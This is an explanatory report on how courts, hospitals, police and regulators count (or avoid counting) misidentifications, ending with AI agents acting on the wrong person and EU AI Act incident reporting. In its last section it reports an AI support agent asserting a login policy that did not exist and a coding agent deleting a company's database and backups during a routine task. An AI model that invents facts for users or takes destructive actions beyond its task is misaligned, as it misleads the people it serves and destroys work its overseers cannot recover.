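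Officers still risk liability if they ignore evidence in front of them. Jennifer Heath Box spent three days in a Florida jail in December 2022 after deputies mistook her for a wanted woman. In September 2025 a federal judge denied the deputies immunity and let her lawsuit go ahead. The Institute for Justice's *Victory* (2025) attributes the arrest to the deputies' failure to notice obvious evidence, though the institute is a law firm that campaigns against qualified immunity.

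### Jailing the wrong person on a valid warrant

The law is especially lenient toward institutions when a warrant names the wrong person. In the early 1970s Leonard McCollan showed Texas police a doctored driving licence with his own photograph and his brother Linnie's name, then skipped bail. The resulting warrant named Linnie, and police in Dallas arrested him. He protested for days before anyone compared him with a photograph of the wanted man.

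A federal appeals court held that a sheriff had a duty to take reasonable care that a prisoner was the person on the warrant and not someone with a similar name, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *Rolling Down Hill*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1979. It ruled that because the warrant was valid, the three days that Linnie, the prisoner, spent in jail did not violate the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away liberty without due process of law.

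McGonigle (1980) explains in *Constitutional Law* that due process does not require a sheriff to set up procedures for checking a prisoner's protests of mistaken identity. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. McCollan* counted eight days of detention in all and argued that the Constitution did require procedures reasonably designed to establish who a prisoner was.

In the later case *Brady v. Dill*, a man argued that officers who arrest the person named on a warrant must release him if they come to believe he is innocent. An appeals court held that *Baker* ruled out his claim. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2006) also applied *Baker*, and found an arrest reasonable despite an obvious difference in race between the person arrested and the person wanted, because many other details were similar.

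Officers from one Florida department arrested a man named David Sosa twice, four years apart, on a warrant for a different David Sosa. The second time, he spent three days in jail. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the detention was too short to give him a constitutional claim, the Institute for Justice (2024) reports. After the ruling, other men named David Sosa, who could easily be arrested by mistake too, began working with the institute.

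Counting misidentifications barely changes a jail's expected liability for short detentions like these, because under *Baker* the jail usually owes nothing under the Constitution whether or not it counts them. A good record of Sosa's first arrest might have prevented the second, but the department did not have to pay for lacking one. State law can be stricter, and the Supreme Court left open whether someone in McCollan's position could sue under it for false imprisonment.

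### When a database is wrong

American courts can punish illegal police searches by refusing to let prosecutors use what the police found. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Dean Herring was wanted anywhere. A clerk in neighbouring Dale County found a warrant in her database. She could not find the paper copy, and learned that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier. She reported the mistake within 15 minutes, but by then officers had arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

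In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use evidence police had found because of a database error. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that excluding evidence can let a guilty person go free, so courts should do it only when it would deter serious misconduct. He counted deliberate, reckless and grossly negligent acts as serious and, in some circumstances, "recurring or systemic negligence". A single careless database error did not qualify. The decision extended a long-standing exception for officers who act in good faith, which the Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States* traces to a case about defective search warrants.

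Herring's case therefore depended partly on how often Dale County's database was wrong. Roberts relied on the investigator, who had never had reason to doubt the county's information, and on two clerks who could not remember a similar mistake. One clerk had testified that there had been problems "several times", but she later corrected herself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the county had no routine practice of checking the database for accuracy. The lack of known errors helped the prosecution even though no one had systematically looked for any.

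If an audit had found 50 withdrawn warrants still in the database, Herring would have had a much better argument that the problem was systemic. Counting therefore raises the chance that prosecutors lose evidence, at least until the county fixes the database. Herring's lawyers feared that the ruling would encourage departments to keep their officers ignorant. Roberts thought this fear was unfounded, because courts would still exclude evidence if police were reckless in maintaining a warrant system. But a defendant would have to prove recklessness, and would often need the department's own files to do it.

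*Herring v. United States* (2009), a Harvard Law Review comment named after the case, warned that the Court's broad language might excuse any merely negligent police misconduct. A stricter rule would not directly help most innocent people, since police find nothing on them to exclude. Ginsburg nevertheless worried about them most. Careless records would harm them and, she argued, they could not realistically sue, because the officer would have immunity and *Monell* would protect the department.

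### Careless and wilful errors in credit reports

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau that violates the law carelessly owes its victims their actual losses and their legal fees. If the violation is wilful, the bureau can owe each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss, plus punitive damages. In *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that wilful violations include reckless ones.

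If a bureau found 10,000 mixed files and did nothing, its list would be good evidence of recklessness, and lawyers could use it to identify members of a class action. Statutory damages alone could total $1 million to $10 million, although since the *Ramirez* ruling on standing, only people with a concrete injury could claim them in federal court. The trial documents in that case included TransUnion's 2011 attempt to sort false alerts from plausible ones.

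But TransUnion would not have been safe from liability if it had never sorted the alerts. Treasury officials had warned it repeatedly, and it had already lost the Cortez case over the same product. A bureau that finds mixed files and improves its matching can also more easily show that it used the reasonable procedures the Act requires. So counting raises expected liability for a bureau that ignores the result and lowers it for one that fixes the problem.

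### Who pays for police lawsuits?

Lawsuits can discourage counting only if the people who decide whether to count care about the cost. Joanna Schwartz, the law professor who studied what police learn from lawsuits, also studied who pays for them in *Police Indemnification* (2014). She obtained records for 2006 to 2011 from 44 large police agencies and 37 small and medium-sized ones. The large jurisdictions paid more than $730 million in civil rights cases. Officers paid about 0.02% of that, and contributed in only 0.41% of the roughly 9,225 cases that victims won or settled. In the smaller jurisdictions, officers paid nothing.

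Given these figures, the *Monell* rule matters less than it appears to. A city can avoid liability for its own policies because no one has proven a pattern, and still pay when a victim wins a suit against one of its officers. A record of past errors would add most to the city's costs when the officer has immunity or nobody can identify who made the mistake.

Immunity also decides fewer cases than people often assume. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Schwartz examined 1,183 lawsuits against police in five federal court districts. Officials could have raised the defence in 979 of them, and courts dismissed 38, or 3.9%, because of it. The study could not include people who never sued because they or their lawyers expected to lose on immunity grounds, so the doctrine's full effect is probably larger.

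The police chief may not notice the cost either. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016), which covered 100 jurisdictions, found that some pay settlements from the police budget, while others use a central fund or an insurer. Some departments that pay from their own budgets receive extra money when settlements cost more than expected. A chief in that position has little financial reason to prevent errors, but also little reason to avoid counting them, though the city's lawyers may feel differently.

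In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz used documents and interviews to study whether 26 law enforcement agencies learned from the lawsuits against them. She found that officials rarely had much useful information about the suits. Some departments deliberately ignored them. Others tried to collect the information but ran into technical problems, human error or sabotage by staff. The agencies were not a random sample, so the study shows that both deliberate and accidental ignorance occur but not which is more common.

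Schwartz's work on hospitals challenges the theory that the law rewards institutions for not knowing. Hospitals can be liable for ordinary carelessness, so they have good reason to fear records of their mistakes. Yet in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), based on a national survey and 35 interviews, Schwartz found that many hospitals used malpractice claims to learn about errors. Hospitals have some legal protection for internal safety reviews that police departments generally lack, which may partly explain the difference between them.

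### Strategic ignorance

The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Unknowers* (2019) that ignorance can be an asset. She calls it strategic ignorance when people and institutions create or exploit gaps in knowledge to avoid liability for their actions. A manager can do this without destroying a document or lying, by deciding not to commission a study, defining a problem so narrowly that few cases qualify, or leaving information spread among offices that never share it.

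Psychologists study a similar habit in individuals. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel define deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They focus on information that costs almost nothing to obtain, because someone who avoids an expensive search may only be saving money.

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. When they knew both amounts, 74% chose the equal split. A second group knew only their own payment. The $6 option might give the stranger more or less than the $5 option, and participants could find out which by clicking a button for free. About 44% did not click. Among participants in this second group whose $6 option would give the stranger less, only 38% chose the equal split.

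Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so people may avoid unwelcome facts even without legal pressure. In a 2023 review of such experiments, Linh Vu and colleagues found that about 40% of participants chose not to learn how their decisions affected others. But the participants were individuals playing for a few dollars, while a police department's failure to count could result from many small decisions by people who never thought about liability.

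### Simpler reasons for not counting

Old software and a lack of staff can produce the same gap in the records as fear of lawsuits. Dale County's warrant database had no electronic connection to the court clerk's, although both offices were in the same building. To remove a withdrawn warrant, someone had to find the paper copy in one of two or three places, return it to the clerk and update the database by hand. The county is more likely to have inherited this arrangement than to have chosen it as a legal strategy. TransUnion said its systems could not produce some of the figures Ramirez's lawyers wanted, and immigration officials told GAO that Congress had never required them to collect data on citizens.

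The explanations do make different predictions.

| Evidence to look for | If fear of liability is the main reason | If cost or neglect is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New software makes counting almost free | Institutions still do not count | Many begin to count |
| A law keeps error counts out of court | Institutions begin to count | Little changes |
| Internal emails about a proposed count | Lawyers advise against it or restrict who sees it | Nobody has the time or the job of doing it |
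| Other records at the same institution | Good, except for records of errors | Poor in general |

Researchers could test whether fear of liability discourages counting by comparing places before and after a change in the law. In 2020, Colorado removed qualified immunity as a defence to certain state-law claims against police. If fear of liability does discourage counting, Colorado departments might have become more reluctant to record misidentifications than similar departments elsewhere. But the same law introduced other police reforms and reporting duties, so researchers would have to separate their effects.

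The evidence suggests that American liability rules are not the whole explanation. *Monell* applies to local governments, so it cannot explain why Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not know how many citizens it had arrested. In England and Wales, chief constables are liable for their officers' unlawful conduct without proof of a pattern, yet British forces have no reliable count of wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. The Los Angeles sheriff had a count of mistaken jailings (1,480) that reporters could request, even though the department faced lawsuits over them.

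Fear of embarrassment could explain some of these gaps even where the law gives no reason to avoid a count. A police chief who doesn't have to worry about lawsuits may still fear bad press. Internal emails might show whether this fear or neglect was the reason. A law that only kept the figures out of court would not remove the fear.

### How courts can make ignorance expensive

Negligence law can treat a failure to gather information as a fault. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Their crews had missed the weather forecasts because the tugs had no working radios. The owners argued that they had followed industry custom, since few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful and affordable precaution.

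By the same reasoning, a company that could cheaply check its matches might be negligent for not doing so, even if none of its competitors did. Counting misidentifications would then lower its expected liability, because the count would be evidence of care. This argument is more promising against companies than against cities, since a claim under *Monell* requires more than negligence, and many states limit ordinary negligence claims against their governments.

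In criminal cases, courts can also discourage police from relying on unchecked matches by excluding the resulting evidence. In Cleveland, police obtained a warrant to search a murder suspect's home without telling the judge that they had relied on facial recognition. According to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology*, the trial judge threw out the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief*, written for an association of defence lawyers, argues that the detective's false statements were intentional or reckless. If they were, the case would fall outside *Herring*'s protection for isolated carelessness.

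In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, went further and refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, the Florence police detective whose investigation led to Osorio's arrest. ID Tech reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He saw good reason to believe that the warrant would not have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

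Kilmer argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith decided that qualified immunity did not protect the detective at this stage. If other courts agree, an officer could not avoid liability merely because the false match came from a fairly new technology. Officers would also have a reason to write down their independent evidence before an arrest, which would make the files easier to audit later.

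Kilmer denies doing anything wrong, and the ruling does not establish that he did. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge generally has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Kilmer could raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence, and officials can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial. Judges elsewhere do not have to follow a district court's decision. The ruling also concerns one detective's conduct, so it does not require Florence to find out how many other people its officers have misidentified.

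The ruling also does not conflict with the dismissal of Porcha Woodruff's case, because the carjacking victim had picked her from a photo lineup after the facial recognition search. An officer in Kentucky could perhaps meet Meredith's requirement with a photo lineup too, and still arrest an innocent person whom the witness picked because the software had found a lookalike of the culprit.

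## Which institutions do count misidentifications, and what did counting change?

Some American hospitals automatically count how often doctors enter orders for the wrong patient, despite the risk of malpractice suits. Police in London and Detroit publish figures on facial recognition, and a federal regulator has ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to measure its errors.

### Orders for the wrong patient

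A doctor who is interrupted while using electronic records can easily order a drug or a scan for the wrong patient. Doctors who notice usually cancel the order and enter it again for the right patient, which leaves a pattern in the hospital's logs that software can search for. The "retract-and-reorder" measure, described in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), counts cases in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten.

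The clinician only has to notice the error. The software records it, labels it and pools it with the others. The same logs also give the total number of orders, which is the denominator.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut, Schechter and colleagues tested the measure at four New York hospitals. They phoned clinicians soon after the software flagged an event and asked what had happened. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Some of the others were coincidences, as when a doctor cancelled a duplicate order and then ordered the same thing for someone else. The researchers applied this percentage to the 6,885 events in the hospitals' logs for 2009.

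- Estimated wrong-patient orders in 2009: 6,885 × 76.2% ≈ 5,246

That is about 14 a day. A voluntary reporting system would have recorded as many only if clinicians had stopped 14 times a day to write up mistakes they had already fixed.

In the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Only 10.6% came from doctors clicking on the name next to the one they wanted, which was the explanation that earlier focus groups and surveys had suggested.

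The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group saw a pop-up with the patient's identity and had to click to confirm it. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before placing an order. The third ordered as usual. Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the pop-up reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%. Unlike clicking through a pop-up, typing a patient's age requires looking it up.

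### What hospitals learned from later trials

Many hospitals used to register newborns under names such as "Babyboy", which made them easy to confuse. Adelman and colleagues reported in 2015 that retract-and-reorder events fell by 36% when two intensive care units switched to names that included the mother's first name. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, now requires distinct names for newborns.

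Another trial contradicted a federal safety guide, which recommended in 2016 that doctors should be able to open only one patient's record at a time. Researchers randomly limited some clinicians to one record and let others open up to four. Across 12.1 million orders by 3,356 clinicians, the group limited to one record did not make fewer wrong-patient errors. Wrong-patient orders are so rare that a trial of this size would hardly be possible without an automated count.

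Photographs seem to help too. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield, Joyce and colleagues, 2020) examined about 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer errors when the screen showed the patient's face. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that a photograph was associated with 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may have differed in other ways, though the second adjusted for several of these differences.

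The National Quality Forum, which reviews measures of healthcare quality, endorsed retract-and-reorder in 2015, and federal health officials and the Joint Commission recommend it. But recommending the measure does not produce a national total. Salmasian and colleagues cite an estimate of about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States, calculated by multiplying an error rate from a few studies by the number of orders nationwide. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed research up to 2021 and included 15 papers.

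The measure misses wrong-patient orders that nobody notices in time, which are the ones most likely to hurt someone. A falling count could therefore mean that doctors are making fewer of these errors or that they are quickly catching fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors place 1,000 wrong-patient orders a year and quickly catch 80% of them. The software would flag 800 events. If the doctors became busier and caught only 60%, it would flag 600, and the hospital would appear to have cut these errors by a quarter.

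This problem is less serious in the trial of pop-ups and typing, because both checks came before the order and probably had little effect on whether doctors noticed a mistake afterwards. Photographs may help doctors notice mistakes as well as avoid them. If so, the measure would understate their benefit, because it would count a larger share of the remaining errors.

### London's false alerts

London's Metropolitan Police scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. When the system raises an alert, an officer reviews it and decides whether to stop the person. The force's first annual report, covering the year to September 2025, recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to each of the others for less than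 five minutes. The cameras led to 962 arrests in the same period, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

A later statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for "last year", perhaps because it uses the calendar year.

The share of stops that began with a false alert is a harder test than the share of all faces. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Garbett is a Green Party politician who wants the force to stop using the cameras. If the 12 false alerts come from the same year, and officers stopped all 12 people, the share would be:

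- 12 ÷ (1,130 + 925) ≈ 0.6%

So by the force's own count, the cameras rarely pick out the wrong person, whichever denominator is used.

Many of the 925 people officers let go were probably correct matches, so the number of false alerts does not explain why they were let go. Watchlists include people under court orders, such as sex offenders, and officers might stop them just to check that they are obeying the conditions. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some of the 925 could also have been on the watchlist by mistake, which the force would not count as a false alert. Officers do not have to record a stop, so an outsider can't sort the 925 into these groups.

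A false alert can also lead to a worse encounter than the brief ones in the annual report. In February 2024 the cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Garbett writes that they held him for 30 minutes, until he showed them a photo of his passport. This happened before the period the annual report covers, so Thompson is not one of the ten.

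### Were the false alerts racially biased?

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on the share of false alerts that would be expected to involve Black people.

With eight out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with chance only if the expected share is at least 44%. About 14% of Londoners are Black, but the people who walk past the cameras are not a cross-section of London, because 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller white population than the London average. Software is also more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnicity, so if the watchlist contained many Black people, Black passers-by would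 have more chances of a false match even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, so nobody can later work out how many were Black. The force could have observers estimate this at a sample of deployments. It could also publish the expected share it used in its own test.

The force relies partly on the National Physical Laboratory, which tested its software and found it balanced between ethnic groups at the match thresholds the force uses. The test is good evidence about the software, but it did not cover how officers classified real alerts.

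### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026. They argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found the rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

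Mark Rowley, the head of the force, said the judgment showed that accuracy and fairness "were part of the design from the beginning". But the judges had stressed that they were not considering the technology's merits. They refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and reach because these did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. The claimants also did not argue that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also points to significant questions that the narrow challenge left open. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reports that the claimants planned to appeal.

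The annual count has so far served mainly as an argument for more cameras. The force announced more deployments when it published the report. But oversight has changed some practices. London's deputy mayor for policing told a committee in January 2026 that a review by the mayor's office had led to a requirement that images have more pixels, which reduces the disparity between groups.

### Detroit's shrinking number of searches

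Since 2019, Detroit police policy has allowed facial recognition only for violent crimes and home invasions, and only as a source of leads. The police also send the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, weekly reports on the number of searches, the crimes involved and the leads produced.

In June 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They must have independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before showing a witness the suspect's picture. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

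Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026) gives the number of searches for four years.

| Year | Searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The police use the software less, probably partly because of the settlement. Porcha Woodruff's 2023 lawsuit may already have made them more cautious. One commissioner, Victoria Camille, welcomed the decline and said the board wanted to reserve facial recognition for "the last resort".

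It is harder to tell whether the police also use the technology better. If officers now searched only with good photographs in suitable cases, a larger share of searches should produce leads, but only one of the nine searches in 2025 did. An examiner who rejects doubtful matches will also produce fewer leads, however, and nine searches are too few to distinguish good practice from bad luck. All nine were for Black males, which is equally hard to interpret because about 78% of the city's residents are Black.

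The absence of a known wrongful arrest in 2025 is weak evidence too. Suppose one search in 50 leads to the arrest of an innocent person. At that rate, 136 searches would produce two or three wrongful arrests, while nine would most likely produce none (0.98^9 ≈ 83%). The police would look much more careful even if they had changed nothing except the number of searches.

Fewer searches still mean fewer chances to jail an innocent person. They can also leave crimes unsolved that a search could have solved, and the reports don't measure that. The reports may also omit searches by outsiders, such as the one that led Maryland police to Kimberlee Williams.

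The audit of old warrants would be more informative than the search totals. Auditors could follow each warrant to its outcome and count how many named the wrong person and how many rested on independent evidence. Publishing those figures would give Detroit an error rate for the years when it used the software most.

### The order against Rite Aid

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or tell them to leave. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The software had a higher false positive rate in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and Rite Aid had placed it disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

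In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable precautions when using facial recognition software. According to the complaint, the company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had let staff add poor-quality photographs to the database, and had no procedure for tracking false matches or how staff acted on them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme it had ended more than three years earlier.

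The regulator could still identify many probable errors from the company's own alerts. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person's photograph, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so most of the alerts must have been false. Rite Aid could have made the same check without asking customers for identification. The check would miss a local customer who was mistaken for a local thief, so it gives only a minimum number of errors.

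The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The company would have to test any similar biometric system under realistic conditions before using it and at least once a year afterward. The tests had to examine whether errors varied with characteristics such as race, sex and age. The company also had to investigate complaints and shut down any system whose risks it could not control.

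These rules covered much of what had been missing, but they never produced a public error rate for facial recognition in Rite Aid's shops. The company went bankrupt twice and closed its last shops in October 2025, about three years before the ban would have ended. The order did not apply to other retailers, although the complaint showed them that a regulator might treat a failure to track false matches as unfair to customers.

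### Who ordered the counts, and who checked them

| Institution | Who wanted the count | Where the data come from | Who checks the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Researchers; national bodies later recommended it | Logs of clinicians' orders | Researchers, through interviews with clinicians |
| Metropolitan Police | The force, which promised annual figures | Alerts and officers' decisions about them | Mainly the force; a laboratory tested the software |
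| Detroit police | The city, through police policy; the settlement added an audit | Police records of searches | A civilian board receives reports; a court can enforce the settlement |
| Rite Aid | A federal regulator | Tests of any future system, and complaints | The regulator could have demanded the results |

The hospitals' count is the most convincing. Doctors create the data by correcting their own mistakes, which they have to do anyway, and researchers ask some of them whether the software interpreted their actions correctly. London's count depends more on the judgement of the organisation whose accuracy is in question. Detroit mostly reports how often it uses the software, so without the audit its figures don't list any errors to check.

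Institutions can start counting without an outside order, as the hospital researchers did. An order can help when an institution has little interest in the answer. Congress, for example, allowed Secure Flight to launch only if it produced few false positives. But the order to Rite Aid came three years after the company had stopped using the software, too late to help the customers it had misidentified.

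### Gaming and narrow definitions

Critics of performance targets often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to make it look good. A hospital that punished doctors for retract-and-reorder events might lead them to wait eleven minutes before cancelling an order for the wrong patient. The count would fall, but patients would be in more danger. Spector and colleagues try to avoid provoking fear of punishment in their interviews by asking open questions about what happened instead of asking doctors to admit an error.

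Even an honest choice of definition can greatly change a count. The same researchers tested a related measure for detecting orders with the wrong frequency, such as twice a day instead of once. Allowing 30 minutes instead of five for the cancellation raised the count from 6,184 events to 13,186. The share that interviews confirmed as errors hardly changed, at 88% and 86%. A hospital could therefore halve its published total by shortening the window, without making its orders any safer.

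A loose target can be as misleading as a narrow definition. The College of Policing's usual limit of 0.1% would allow 3,000 false alerts for three million faces scanned. London's police stopped fewer people than that in 2025, so they could have been wrong about every one of them and still met the standard.

The easiest way to avoid false alerts is to raise very few alerts of any kind. In a trial at London railway stations, police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match, a lower rate than the Metropolitan Police reported. The trial would look like a success if judged only by its false alert rate, but police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

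These are good reasons to distrust a single percentage, but weaker reasons not to count. Critics could challenge London's figures because the force had published enough detail, whereas Rite Aid had never calculated a false match rate for outsiders to challenge. An institution can also make its rates harder to game by setting its definitions before it collects the data and publishing the numbers behind each rate. London's police could publish, without names, whether the person flagged in each alert was arrested, stopped and released, not stopped, or lost in the crowd. Readers who thought the force's definition of a false alert was too narrow could then apply their own.

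## Who records the harm when an AI agent acts on the wrong person?

Facial recognition software and credit alerts propose a match to an officer or a salesman, who decides what to do about it. An AI agent carries out tasks by acting in other systems, such as by sending messages or changing records, so it can act on the wrong person before anyone has looked at the match. Under the reporting rules now in force or scheduled, the only organisation likely to have a record of the error is the one running the agent, and it may not know that the record shows an error.

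### How an agent picks the wrong person

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle customers' emails, and a customer named Daniel Okafor writes that someone has stolen his card. The agent finds two Daniel Okafors in the bank's database and blocks the wrong man's card. The bank's software checks that the customer number exists and that the agent has permission to block cards. Both are true, so the block goes through. The man whose card was blocked can't pay for his shopping, and the thief can keep spending with the stolen card.

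The same wrong choice can do other damage. If the agent replies to the wrong Daniel, it tells a stranger about somebody else's account. If it mistakes the two records for duplicates and merges them, it creates a mixed file like those at the credit bureaus. The merge may be hard to undo if the agent deletes one of the originals.

The agent might also pass its choice to a second agent that investigates fraud. If the message contains only a customer number, the second agent cannot tell that there was another Daniel and will treat a guess as a fact. Something similar happened to Kimberlee Williams in Maryland. Software had "suggested" her face, but she was later described as a woman whom somebody "recognized".

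### The failures on record are mostly of other kinds

AI agent failures made the news in 2025 and 2026, but few, if any, public reports from those years describe an agent that mistook one person for another.

In 2025, users of Cursor, a coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. The company's AI support agent told them this was expected under a new login policy, but Fortune reported that no such policy existed. In March 2026, Meta confirmed that an internal agent had given an engineer faulty advice. The engineer followed it and exposed sensitive company and user data to other employees for about two hours, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026).

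The following month, Cursor's coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for the car trade. The agent was working on a routine task at the time, according to the founder's account in Willing's *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes two more failures involving AI chat systems. One exposed millions of customer interactions with a retailer, and in the other an AI agent compromised a consulting firm's internal knowledge system.

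These incidents were all easier to notice than a misidentification. PocketOS could hardly overlook the loss of its database. Cursor's customers had the same problem at the same time, and one posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, where others could compare their experiences. The wrong Daniel Okafor has no such group to turn to, and to the bank his blocked card looks like any other card it meant to block.

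So the lack of public cases is weak evidence that agents rarely make this mistake. They may make it less often than human clerks do, but an outsider can't tell.

### What Europe requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act includes the broadest of the three reporting duties. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The usual deadline in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* is 15 days, but it is ten if someone dies and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

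Four kinds of harm can make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The amendments changed only the dates they specifically mentioned, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A company could therefore argue that the duty to report on high-risk systems does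 not cover any systems until December 2027.

The postponement also covers the duty of deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about serious incidents. Deployers are more likely than providers to hear that something went wrong. Once the duty applies, they will have 24 hours to inform the provider, if the European Commission keeps the deadline in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

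The bank in the example would almost certainly not have to report the blocked card, because ordinary customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so even an agent that blocked accounts on suspicion of fraud would probably not be covered.

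Police use of facial recognition to identify people at a distance is on the list, and jailing an innocent person plainly affects a fundamental right. But the draft guidance would limit reports of such breaches to those that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a biometric system that "frequently wrongly identifies people of different ethnical background". On that reading, a single wrongful arrest would not count unless the person died or suffered serious harm to their health.

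The Act's definition contains no condition about scale, so a lawyer for the arrested person could argue that the guidance is too narrow. The Commission argues in the draft that the duty is meant for serious incidents, and that without a filter the authorities would receive reports that require no action. This worry is reasonable for individual reports, but a provider can only know that its system "frequently" misidentifies people if somebody has counted the errors, and Article 73 does not require anyone to report the individual errors that would make up that count.

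The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. The provider of a facial recognition system could therefore blame the officer who made the arrest, as the sheriff's office that runs Florida's police database already does.

Even if companies report their agents' errors, reports of similar errors may go to different offices. When one company makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the EU's AI Office now supervises the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will also receive serious-incident reports for these systems. If a bank built its agent on another company's model, a national authority would generally supervise it. This split matters less than it might because national authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, which could combine the reports.

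People can also complain to the authorities if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. They will be able to ask the deployer what part the AI played in important decisions based on most of the listed high-risk systems. This could help people who would otherwise never learn that software was involved, although police may be able to rely on exceptions in other laws.

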